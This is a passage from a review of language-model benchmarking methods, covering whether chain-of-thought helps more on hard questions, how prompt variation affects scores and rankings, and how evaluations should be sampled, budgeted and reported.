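The Gail and Simon test also assumes that the estimated effects are uncorrelated. This assumption is reasonable for groups with different items, but less reasonable for comparing a strategy's effects on several models that answered the same items. *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* (2024) cites a 1993 version of the test that allows for correlation.

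None of these tests can detect that an evaluator sorted the items badly. In the example with 1,000 equal items, the changes of +50 and −50 points each have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the Gail and Simon test would give overwhelming evidence of a change of sign even though the model and the prompt stayed the same.

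## Does chain-of-thought help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones?

Many researchers expect chain-of-thought to help most on hard questions. A model can answer an easy question directly, so writing out the steps adds little and gives it more chances to make a mistake. A hard question may need intermediate results that the model can use only after writing them down. If this is right, the strategy effect should be near zero or negative on easy questions and grow with difficulty.

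The evidence doesn't support, as a general rule, the claim that chain-of-thought helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones. The clearest supporting result comes from a study that sorted questions by how often models answered them correctly without chain-of-thought. Sorting this way tends to produce the pattern even if chain-of-thought has no effect. Studies that set difficulty independently of the models' answers found small or inconsistent differences, and most didn't compare chain-of-thought with a bare prompt at each level of difficulty.

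### Sorting by success without chain-of-thought

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, started from the observation that people need more time to think about harder problems. They tested four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on nine sets of math, logic and commonsense questions. To measure difficulty, they sampled ten answers to each question without chain-of-thought and sorted the questions by success rate into five levels, from level 1 (above 80%) to level 5 (below 10%).

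Chain-of-thought raised accuracy considerably at difficulty levels 4 and 5. At levels 1 and 2 it made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. Li and colleagues also use difficulty to explain why chain-of-thought helped most with mathematics and least with commonsense questions, since most mathematics questions fell into the harder levels and most commonsense questions into the easier ones.

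Ceilings explain part of this pattern, because a strategy can add at most 20 points to a question at level 1. Regression to the mean may also have exaggerated it if the ten answers used for sorting also served as the baseline, which the paper doesn't specify. In that case, the distortion was probably moderate. A question with a true success rate of 20% gets no correct answers in ten attempts about one time in nine. The paper describes averaging difficulty over all four models, which would reduce the influence of one model's luck, but it also shows separate difficulty distributions for individual models.

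Even with fresh baseline answers, a prompt that only adds randomness would appear to help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. WinoGrande, one of the commonsense sets, has two options per question, so guessing scores 50%. A model that gets such a question right less than 10% of the time is consistently choosing the wrong option. If a new prompt only makes the model guess at random on half of its attempts, its success rate on a question like that rises from 5% to 27.5%, while its success rate on an easy one falls from 90% to 70%.

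This can't happen on GSM8K, where a random number is almost never the right answer, so gains on its hard questions are better evidence that reasoning solves problems the model would otherwise miss.

### Difficulty set without the models' answers

Human difficulty ratings avoid these problems. *Lost in the Logic* (Malik, 2024), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, used a test-preparation site's difficulty ratings for 413 logic-game questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. A typical question asks which cookbooks a publisher can release in the same season under a set of rules. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered each question five times, with the correct option in a different position each time.

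Malik compares few-shot with zero-shot chain-of-thought and concludes that chain-of-thought helps on easy questions but "may hurt hard ones", the opposite of the usual expectation. However, this comparison measures the effect of the worked examples, not of the reasoning. With examples, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the easiest questions rose from 23.6% to as much as 36.3%, while some prompts lowered its accuracy on the hardest. Malik suggests that examples prevent careless mistakes but make the model less likely to find the different line of reasoning that a hard question may need.

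The evidence for this is thin. The comparison covers only 43 questions across five difficulty levels, so the hardest level may contain just a handful. Malik also tried 32 prompts and plotted the most accurate one for each number of examples, which favours prompts that scored well by chance. On the same 43 questions, GPT-4 scored at most 38% with examples and 47% with zero-shot chain-of-thought.

The thesis also includes results for the bare question on the full set. The table shows the effect of each strategy in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

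| Model | Strategy | 65 easiest questions | Other 348 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | +4.9 | +1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Few-shot chain-of-thought, one example | +4.2 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4 | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | +4.0 | +2.8 |
| GPT-4 | Few-shot chain-of-thought, one example | −1.8 | −1.7 |

Zero-shot chain-of-thought helped both models more on the easiest questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The margin of error on the effects for the 65 easiest questions is roughly ±7 points, even if we treat all the answers as independent. With the bare prompt, GPT-3.5 scored only about 21% on the other 348 questions, which is about what guessing among five options would get. Its small gain on those questions may only mean that they were too hard for it, with or without reasoning.

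#### Newer models and multi-step methods

*When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (Leins, Pelleriti et al., 2026) tested newer models on 200 items each from Codeforces (programming problems), Lichess (chess puzzles) and AMC (competition mathematics). It based difficulty on the results of human players and contestants. It mainly studied orchestration (using several model calls to answer one question), but also compared a chain-of-thought prompt with the bare task. The table shows the effect of chain-of-thought in percentage points.

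| Model | Codeforces | Lichess | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +10.0 | +8.5 | −1.0 |
| GPT-OSS Puzzle | +6.0 | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 | −1.0 | +7.0 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 4 | −5.0 | −2.5 | −9.0 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | −10.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| **Average** | **−0.1** | **+1.5** | **−1.4** |

The average effects are in the expected order. Lichess was the hardest set for these models, with 29.5% accuracy when given only the task, and AMC was the easiest, with 89.3%. But all three average effects are compatible with zero, and the sets differ in much more than difficulty.

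The effect of chain-of-thought prompting varied far more between models than between benchmarks. DeepSeek's large gains are probably due in part to how Leins and colleagues produced the prompts. An automatic optimiser wrote the Codeforces and Lichess prompts by testing candidates on DeepSeek itself, whereas the researchers wrote the AMC prompt by hand, and DeepSeek gained nothing on AMC. The chain-of-thought prompt clearly hurt Gemma on the mostly easy AMC questions, lowering its accuracy by 9 points, but Gemma also lost accuracy on the two harder sets.

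These models also used thousands of tokens per question without being told to reason. The chain-of-thought prompt changed their average token use only modestly, to between 0.92 and 1.24 times what they used on the bare task. The comparison therefore measures the effect of asking for reasoning, and can't show what would happen if the models didn't reason.

Leins and colleagues didn't report this comparison by difficulty. Their difficulty analysis instead compares chain-of-thought with three orchestration methods:

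- Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer;
- Best-of-N, in which it chooses among three answers;
- Debate, in which two copies of the model see each other's answers and revise their own, and a judge then writes the final answer.

The advantage of these methods over chain-of-thought showed no sign of rising or falling steadily with difficulty (*p* = 0.69 on Codeforces, 0.97 on Lichess and 0.87 on AMC). A moderate trend could still exist. For Best-of-N on AMC, the 95% interval for the change in the odds ratio against chain-of-thought runs from a 50% fall to a 73% rise with each standard deviation of difficulty.

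#### Telling a model to doubt itself

Some prompts do seem to help certain models more on harder tasks. *DoubtBench* (Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi, 2027) tested whether telling a model that it is uncertain improves its accuracy when the prompt already tells it to check its work. A program generated the 6,400 tasks at three difficulty levels, so the models' answers again played no part in the sorting. For Phi 3.5 Mini, the effect rose from +0.8 points on easy tasks to +4.5 on hard ones. For Tulu 3 SFT, it rose from −0.4 to +2.7. Qwen and Mistral models didn't show this pattern, and Ahuja and colleagues treat the difficulty results as exploratory.

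The self-doubt sentence isn't a chain-of-thought instruction. One of the two versions of each task did ask for intermediate steps, but the paper doesn't compare accuracy on the two versions by difficulty. It does show that the benefit of self-doubt can depend on whether the prompt already asks for reasoning. With the sentence added, Phi gained 5.3 points when the prompt didn't ask for steps and lost 0.1 when it did. The sentence may have led Phi to work through problems more fully, which asking for steps already achieved.

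### Do the written steps affect the answer?

The content of a chain of thought can improve an answer only if the model uses the steps it has written. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether models do this. They took questions that a model had answered correctly with several steps of reasoning, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. They counted the error as having carried through if the final answer was now wrong.

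The table shows how often this happened, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets. BBH is BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | BBH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

For each model, planted errors carried through more often on the benchmarks where its normal accuracy was lower. DeepSeek fits this pattern, although Jia and Mu describe it as an exception because its rate was lower on MMLU than on GSM8K. It was also more accurate on MMLU. DeepSeek's rates were low overall, which suggests that training a model to reason makes it better at recovering from a wrong step.

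The size of the trend is less certain. Two people labelled a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found that errors had carried through in none of the GSM8K cases, 15% of the MMLU cases and 24% of the BBH cases. In the original labels, the rate for the same BBH cases was 44%, partly because the scoring code had rejected some correct answers.

The type of error also matters more than the paper's summary implies. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of error. But on the multi-step arithmetic tasks in BBH, a changed number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for a misleading sentence.

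These results partly support the usual expectation. Written steps influence the answer more on hard questions, so chain-of-thought can change the outcome more there, for better or worse. Because the experiment only planted bad steps, it can't show whether written steps more often help or hurt in ordinary use. It also includes no comparison with answers given without reasoning.

It also casts doubt on the idea that chain-of-thought hurts on easy questions by giving the model more chances to make an error. On GSM8K, Gemma still reached the right answer after about 96% of the planted errors. If it recovers as often from its own errors, they should rarely make it miss an easy question it can otherwise solve.

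### When the baseline already includes reasoning

Comparisons between easy and hard questions can also be distorted if models reason in the baseline without being asked to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* compares two baselines for 29 open models. In the first, the prompt asks for only the final answer. In the second, the evaluator writes the opening of the answer for the model and stops it after 16 more tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning.

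With the first baseline, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens for 43% of the questions on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Most of these longer replies contained reasoning. They were more common on harder questions, with difficulty measured by how often other models got the question wrong. Each extra 10 points of difficulty multiplied the odds of a longer reply by 1.11.

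Unprompted reasoning can hide a benefit of chain-of-thought prompting on hard questions. Suppose chain-of-thought adds 20 points over an immediate answer on both easy and hard questions, and a model reasons unprompted on 30% of the easy ones. If the hard questions are 80 points harder, that share rises to about 50%. If unprompted reasoning works as well as prompted reasoning, the measured gain is 14 points on easy questions and only 10 on hard ones, even though the true effect is the same on both.

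The choice of baseline also complicates the claim that chain-of-thought is losing its value as models improve. Earlier research found that it mainly helps models that don't reason unprompted, which are often older or smaller, but the baseline in that research left models free to reason. On MATH-500, the commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought over a baseline that left it free to reason, and 16.0 over one that kept it from reasoning by starting its reply and cutting it short. Reasoning still helped Qwen4-Max, but asking for it added little because the model usually did it anyway. The 16-point figure may be somewhat too high, since the second baseline can disrupt a model's answer in other ways.

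### Does more reasoning effort help on harder tasks?

Several studies from 2026 compare reasoning-effort levels in current models, but they don't split accuracy by an independent measure of difficulty.

*CaveBench* (2026) tested two models, Sol and Gemini, on 200 questions about physical mechanisms shown in images. Moving from low to high effort raised Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. The questions were much harder for Gemini, so this result contradicts the usual expectation that extra reasoning helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones. However, two models are too few to separate the effect of difficulty from other differences between them. The change in Sol's score also varied by mechanism, from a rise on driven pendulums (40% to 100%) to a fall on another apparatus (70% to 50%). Each of these percentages comes from only ten test cases, and a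 fall from seven correct to five could easily be chance.

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports smaller changes for GPT-5.2 when reasoning effort was raised from medium to extra-high. Its score rose by 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 2.3 on AIME 2025, and fell by 0.5 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The benchmarks cover different subjects, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of difficulty.

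In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared eight models' results task by task. At higher effort, models often solved more tasks overall but failed on some they had solved at lower effort. On GPQA, for example, a model called Inkling solved 21 questions at medium effort that it had not solved at low effort, but failed on five that it had. Here "solved" means at least one correct answer in four attempts. By that standard, a question with a 20% chance of success per attempt goes unsolved 41% of the time, so some of the five failures may be bad luck. In repeated runs on a separate programming benchmark, Sun and colleagues found that such failures occurred about as often as chance would predict.

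They also looked at easy tasks, defined as those a model solved at every effort level. On these tasks, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, which is good evidence that extra reasoning can be wasteful. This comparison can't show whether reasoning hurts accuracy on easy tasks, because the definition excludes any task that a model failed at higher effort.

### A possible peak at medium difficulty

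The gains from extra reasoning may be largest on questions of medium difficulty for the model. On Codeforces, Self-Refine's largest gain over a single call was 10.4 points, in the third of four difficulty groups, compared with only 2.0 in the hardest. None of the orchestration methods helped in the hardest quarter of Lichess, where the models solved few puzzles. On AMC, which was easier for the models, the largest gain came in the hardest quarter. Leins and colleagues suggest that extra computation has little value when a model can't produce a workable solution.

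This pattern is tentative because each group contains only 50 items and the statistical test was for a steady trend rather than a peak. Measuring gains in percentage points also favours the middle of the range.

The evidence therefore doesn't justify using chain-of-thought only on hard questions, or assuming that it will hurt on easy ones. A more direct test could use Leins and colleagues' data, which include answers to the same 600 items under bare and chain-of-thought prompts, along with human difficulty ratings for every item. But it would cover only models that already reason without being asked.

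## How should a benchmark be run and reported?

Evaluators can use one prompt for every model, test many prompts, estimate the results of many prompts from a fraction of the runs, draw a new random prompt for each item, or tune a prompt for each model. These methods estimate different things, and several hide the effect of the prompting strategy. To show that effect, evaluators should run every strategy on the same items at least once and publish how many items each strategy gained and lost.

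### One prompt for every model

Running a benchmark with a single fixed prompt takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it measures performance only under that prompt. Aali and colleagues describe another argument for this approach: the designers of HELM chose simple, generic prompts to encourage developers to build models that don't need "model-specific incantations".

The exact wording of a benchmark's instruction is arbitrary, which is a weakness. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using about 5,000 paraphrased instructions. On most tasks, the top three models under the benchmark's original instruction were not the same as the top three ranked by average or best score across the paraphrases.

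Rankings changed less in a newer study, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reworded the questions of six benchmarks and tested 18 to 21 models on each. Ranking the models by the original wording or by the average over all wordings gave almost the same order (a Kendall's tau of 0.90 to 0.99). But these models ranged from one with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-5.4-Mini, so many pairs were too far apart in ability to change places. Mizrahi and colleagues tested older models and marked many tasks by exact text matching, which can count a correct answer as wrong because its format changed. One prompt is probably enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to rank models of similar ability.

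### Averages, maxima and distributions

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the way to combine scores from many prompts depends on who will use the result. They recommend the average for developers presenting a new model, and the maximum for a company that will put one fixed instruction into a product. The company should confirm its choice on new items, because picking the best prompt inflates its score. For a product with many uses, they propose a combined score:

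combined score = maximum × [1 − (maximum − average)]

On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b had a maximum of 0.74 and an average of 0.17, so its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32. A model that scored 0.50 under every instruction would get 0.50.

Under this formula, a model's combined score can fall when the model improves. Suppose a model averages 0.40 over 200 prompts and scores 0.70 with its best prompt. Its combined score is 0.49. If its score with that prompt rises to 0.90 and nothing else changes, the combined score falls to 0.45. Reporting the maximum and the average separately avoids this problem.

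Neither number shows how success is spread over the items. Suppose model A answers half of the items correctly under every wording and the rest under none, while model B answers every item correctly under half of the wordings. Both average 50%. With five randomly chosen wordings of each item, A is right all five times on half of the items and never on the rest. B is right at least once on 97% of items, but all five times on only 3%. B is better for someone who can check answers and retry, and A is better for someone who can't.

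Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly equal averages on BFCL, which tests whether models call software tools correctly. But GPT-5.4-Mini led by 9.6 points when all five wordings had to succeed, and trailed by 6.8 points when only one had to.

They also report that these two measures put 53% of 118 closely matched pairs of models in opposite orders. This is not very surprising, because with two wordings instead of five, the two measures add up to twice the average. If two models have equal averages, the one that leads on one measure must trail by the same amount on the other. The size of the gaps is more informative, and only 11 of the 118 pairs differed by more than two points on both measures.

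Running the same prompt several times doesn't replace testing several prompts. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for answers to different wordings.

The obvious objection to using many prompts is that they require more computation. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, used up to ten versions of each of 222 questions. That took 2,131 prompts per model, almost ten times as many as asking each question once, and two automated judges scored each of the 36,227 responses.

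### Estimating the distribution from a fraction of the runs

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which runs a small sample of the possible prompt–item pairs and predicts the rest. It works as follows for one model:

1. Take the prompt with the fewest runs so far and pair it with the least-used item it hasn't yet met. Repeat until the budget runs out.
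2. Mark the answers right or wrong.
3. Fit a logistic regression in which P(correct) = 1 / [1 + e^(−(*θ* − *β*))]. Here *θ* is how well the prompt works and *β* is how hard the item is. The fit can also use features of the prompt, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its meaning, so that similar prompts inform each other's estimates.
4. For each prompt, add the marks on the items it met to the predicted chances on the items it didn't meet, and divide by the total number of items.
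5. Sort these estimated scores and read off the median, the 5th percentile or any other point.

PromptEval usually estimated the median score across prompts accurately with 200 runs per task, about 1% of all possible prompt-example pairs. It needed more runs to estimate the extremes, which is a drawback for finding how well the best or worst prompt performs. On MMLU, it estimated the distribution of scores across 100 prompt templates with about as many runs as it takes to test two templates in full.

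The regression also can't represent a strategy that helps on some items and hurts on others, and an average hides this too. Each prompt has a single *θ*, so a prompt with a higher *θ* has a higher predicted chance of success on every item. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted each MMLU subject separately, which allows a prompt to help in one subject and hurt in another, but not to do both within a subject. In their data, scores averaged over all subjects changed little with the template and Llama-3-70B-Instruct always came first, but within a single subject most models' scores had an average range of about 10 points. PromptEval is therefore better suited to a hundred rewordings of one strategy than to a comparison of four strategies, which an evaluator can usually run in full.

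### A new random setting for each item

*Instance-level Randomization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the prompt from item to item within a single run. Each item gets its own random draw of worked examples, task description, layout and option labels. The evaluator repeats the run a few times with new draws and reports the average score.

The argument for this concerns how items move together. When every item shares one setting, a setting that suits the model raises its chances on many items at once. If the mark on each item has variance *v*, and the marks of two items have an average correlation *ρ* from one setting to another, the variance of the score over *m* items is:

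Var(score) = *v*/*m* + (1 − 1/*m*) × *ρv*

Adding items shrinks the first term but not the second. With *v* = 0.2 and 1,000 items, the score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points if *ρ* is zero and 4.7 points if *ρ* is only 0.01. With 10,000 items, the 4.7 points would fall only to 4.5. Drawing a separate setting for each item reduces *ρ*, because a setting that helps on one item no longer applies to the next.

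Li and colleagues needed about 3 runs, compared with about 6.5 for the earlier approach, to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 2 points. The earlier approach varied only one factor between runs, so part of the reduction comes from varying more factors rather than from randomising by item. Their published correlations are also hard to reconcile with the formula. They report a correlation of 0.457 for HellaSwag items under a fixed setting, which would give a 100-item score a standard deviation of about 31 points, but the scores they plot vary by only a few points.

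The method estimates an average over settings, so it can't show which setting helped. An evaluator comparing strategies should keep the strategy fixed within a run and randomise only the details that readers don't care about, such as option labels and the choice of examples. Giving every model the same random choices for each item also keeps the comparison between them fair.

### A prompt tuned for each model

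Tuning estimates the score that a developer could reach with some effort. It needs separate items for choosing the prompt, but the search can be cheap. The most expensive optimisation run by Aali and colleagues cost less than $10. The longer prompts also cost more to use, since the two optimisers added about 1,700 to 1,800 tokens to every question, compared with 164 for zero-shot chain-of-thought. The extra tokens barely raised the average score, which was 66.2% with zero-shot chain-of-thought and 66.3% with the optimisers.

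The best prompt may also depend on which questions the evaluator happened to use. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 prompts for each of three small models on five random samples of GSM8K and MMLU questions. With 200 questions per sample, the rank correlations between samples averaged 0.60 to 0.91, but the prompt that won most often came first in only one to three of the five samples. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, each sample had a different winner. Most of this instability was among prompts with similar scores, so picking the wrong one may lower accuracy only slightly. Still, a developer can't assume that the prompt that wins on one sample will win on another.

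Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is its average score minus a penalty for variation between samples. They say that on GSM8K this matches or improves on choosing by average score, but their results don't fully support that. Over all 18 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size, the method did better in six, worse in four and the same in eight. One likely weakness is that each sample used the same questions for every prompt, so much of the variation reflects how hard the samples were rather than differences between the prompts.

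*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger test of ways to choose a prompt. It is a public dataset of more than 250 million model outputs on 7,800 multiple-choice items. It varies the instruction, option labels, separators, option order and number of worked examples together, giving over 6,500 prompts per item. Because these results already exist, researchers can simulate a selection method that needs few outputs and check its choice against the prompt that scored highest. Picking the best prompt observed so far became reliable only after tens of millions of outputs. Choosing the best value of each feature separately, such as the best label style and then the best separator, worked better with less data.

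DOVE also shows that five worked examples make scores less sensitive to the other features, although they still varied by more than 20 points in many domains. Its most dramatic result, that OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99%, needs careful interpretation because some prompts always put the correct option first and others always put it last. A model that habitually picks the first option would score close to 100% on one set and 0% on the other.

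### Which prompts belong in the average?

The value of an average over prompts depends on which prompts it includes. DOVE includes prompts that label the options with keyboard symbols such as "!" and "@", which few users would write. Most multi-prompt studies also get their paraphrases from a language model. In *The LALA Benchmark*, for example, Qwen3 14B generated all but three of the 2,131 prompts.

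Checks on these paraphrases mostly test whether they keep the original meaning. Human annotators agreed with Faghih and colleagues' automatic check on 97–98% of pairs, and Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing faulty paraphrases hardly changed their rankings. Neither result shows that people phrase questions as the paraphrases do. Faghih and colleagues suggest weighting each wording by how often users write something similar, which would require data from real conversations.

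The same problem applies to an average over strategies, but publishing the separate scores lets readers apply their own weights.

### What a larger budget buys

Testing 10 models with 4 strategies on 1,000 items, with 3 samples per item, takes 120,000 runs. A single pass with one strategy takes 10,000. The next table compares these two designs with three partial ones. It assumes that a model gets about 70% of items right, that repeating the same prompt changes whether the answer is marked right on 12% of items, and that changing the strategy does so on 20%. The last three columns give 95% margins of error for one model, in percentage points.

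| Design | Runs | Score under one strategy | Strategy effect | Average over four strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strategy, all items | 10,000 | ±2.8 | – | – |
| One random strategy per item | 10,000 | ±5.7 | ±8.0 | ±2.8 |
| Four strategies, same 250 items | 10,000 | ±5.7 | ±5.5 | ±4.6 |
| Four strategies, all items | 40,000 | ±2.8 | ±2.8 | ±2.3 |
| Four strategies, all items, three samples | 120,000 | ±2.6 | ±2.1 | ±2.2 |

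Assigning each item a random strategy estimates the average with the fewest runs, but it measures strategy effects poorly because each strategy is tested on different items. Running all four strategies on the same 250 items measures the effects more precisely but the average less precisely. Neither design would reliably detect an effect of 3 points.

Going from 40,000 to 120,000 runs adds little precision and mainly shows how many marks change by chance. A second zero-shot pass shows that with 10,000 more runs, so 50,000 runs give most of the information that 120,000 would. The evaluator can then estimate how many changes are due to the strategy, but can't say with confidence which items changed because of it.

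*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), about the Inspect Evals library, describes a way to decide how many times to sample each item. The evaluator runs 100 items ten times each, then picks a number of samples *K* such that the average variance within an item, divided by *K*, is much smaller than the variance between items. In the paper's example, the average variance is 0.06 within an item and the variance between items is 0.15. Dividing 0.06 by three samples gives 0.02, and more samples would add almost nothing.

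The cost of 50,000 runs depends on the task. At 5,000 tokens per run and $10 per million tokens, they cost $2,500. If each run is a long software task that uses a million tokens, they cost $500,000, and a single pass costs $100,000.

When models are expensive to run, the evaluator has to cut items, models or strategies. Faghih and colleagues simulated testing two wordings on half of the items each, which takes as many model calls as testing one wording on all of them. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 items, the estimated average fell within 5 points of its full value at least 95% of the time for every model. On their 106 MATH-500 items, only 29% of the models met this standard. An estimate within 5 points is precise enough to describe a model, but not to rank models with similar scores.

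Another option is to stop early. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a proposed standard for evaluating language models in software engineering, recommends starting with a few runs and adding more until the estimate is precise enough or the money runs out. Evaluators should judge precision by the width of the interval around the estimate. If they stop as soon as one model looks significantly better, they will find too many false differences.

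### A reporting form

The form below contains what a reader needs to check a ranking and reuse the results. It uses invented numbers for two models, A and B, tested on 1,000 items.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategy and marking rule | Full text of all prompts; medium reasoning effort; 4,096-token limit; code reads the letter after "Answer:"; 0.8% of replies unreadable |
| Scores under each strategy (zero-shot, few-shot, zero-shot chain-of-thought, few-shot chain-of-thought) | A: 70.0, 71.2, 74.0, 73.1; B: 71.5, 71.0, 72.1, 75.0 |
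| Paired difference between models | Zero-shot chain-of-thought: A leads by 1.9 ± 2.8 points (110 items only A got right, 91 only B) |
| A's strategy effect by stratum, zero-shot chain-of-thought | Arithmetic (400 items): +9.0 ± 4.3; reading (350): −2.0 ± 4.7; science (250): +4.4 ± 5.5 |
| Weights behind the average | 40%, 35% and 25%, by number of items: overall effect +4.0; with equal weights: +3.8 |
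| Items A gained and lost, zero-shot chain-of-thought | 120 gained, 80 lost; a repeat of zero-shot gained 60 and lost 60 |

The paired interval comes from the items that only one of the models got right. If *b* is the number that only A got right, *c* the number that only B got right and *N* the total, then:

standard error = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*] / *N*

Here that is 1.4 points, which gives a margin of ±2.8 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different items would widen the margin to ±3.9 points, so publishing only a separate interval for each model discards information. The same formula gives the intervals for strategy effects, where *b* and *c* are the numbers of items gained and lost.

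The item counts help readers avoid reading too much into a stratum's result. In the example, chain-of-thought appears to hurt A on reading, but the interval of −6.7 to +2.7 includes zero. If the strata are difficulty levels, the evaluator should also state on the form how they were assigned, since sorting items by the tested model's own answers can create a spurious pattern.

The last row shows changes that the score hides. When Faghih and colleagues added chain-of-thought prompting for 21 models on TruthfulQA, average accuracy rose only from 44.4% to 45.1%. But on average, a model's success rate over the different wordings rose on 21% of questions and fell on 20%. Some of these changes would have happened anyway. When the researchers repeated an unchanged test on GSM8K, success rates changed on 5.5% to 11.6% of questions, depending on the model. This is why the form includes a repeat of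 zero-shot.

If developers tuned their own prompts, the form should also include how many prompts they tried and which items they used to choose among them. Aali and colleagues warn that tuning could encourage leaderboard gaming unless developers report their search budgets or follow common rules on which prompts they may use. If a language model marks the answers, the form should include its prompt too. Maia Polo and colleagues gave a GPT-4o-mini judge 100 prompts for comparing four models of similar ability, and 36% of the prompts changed the ranking.
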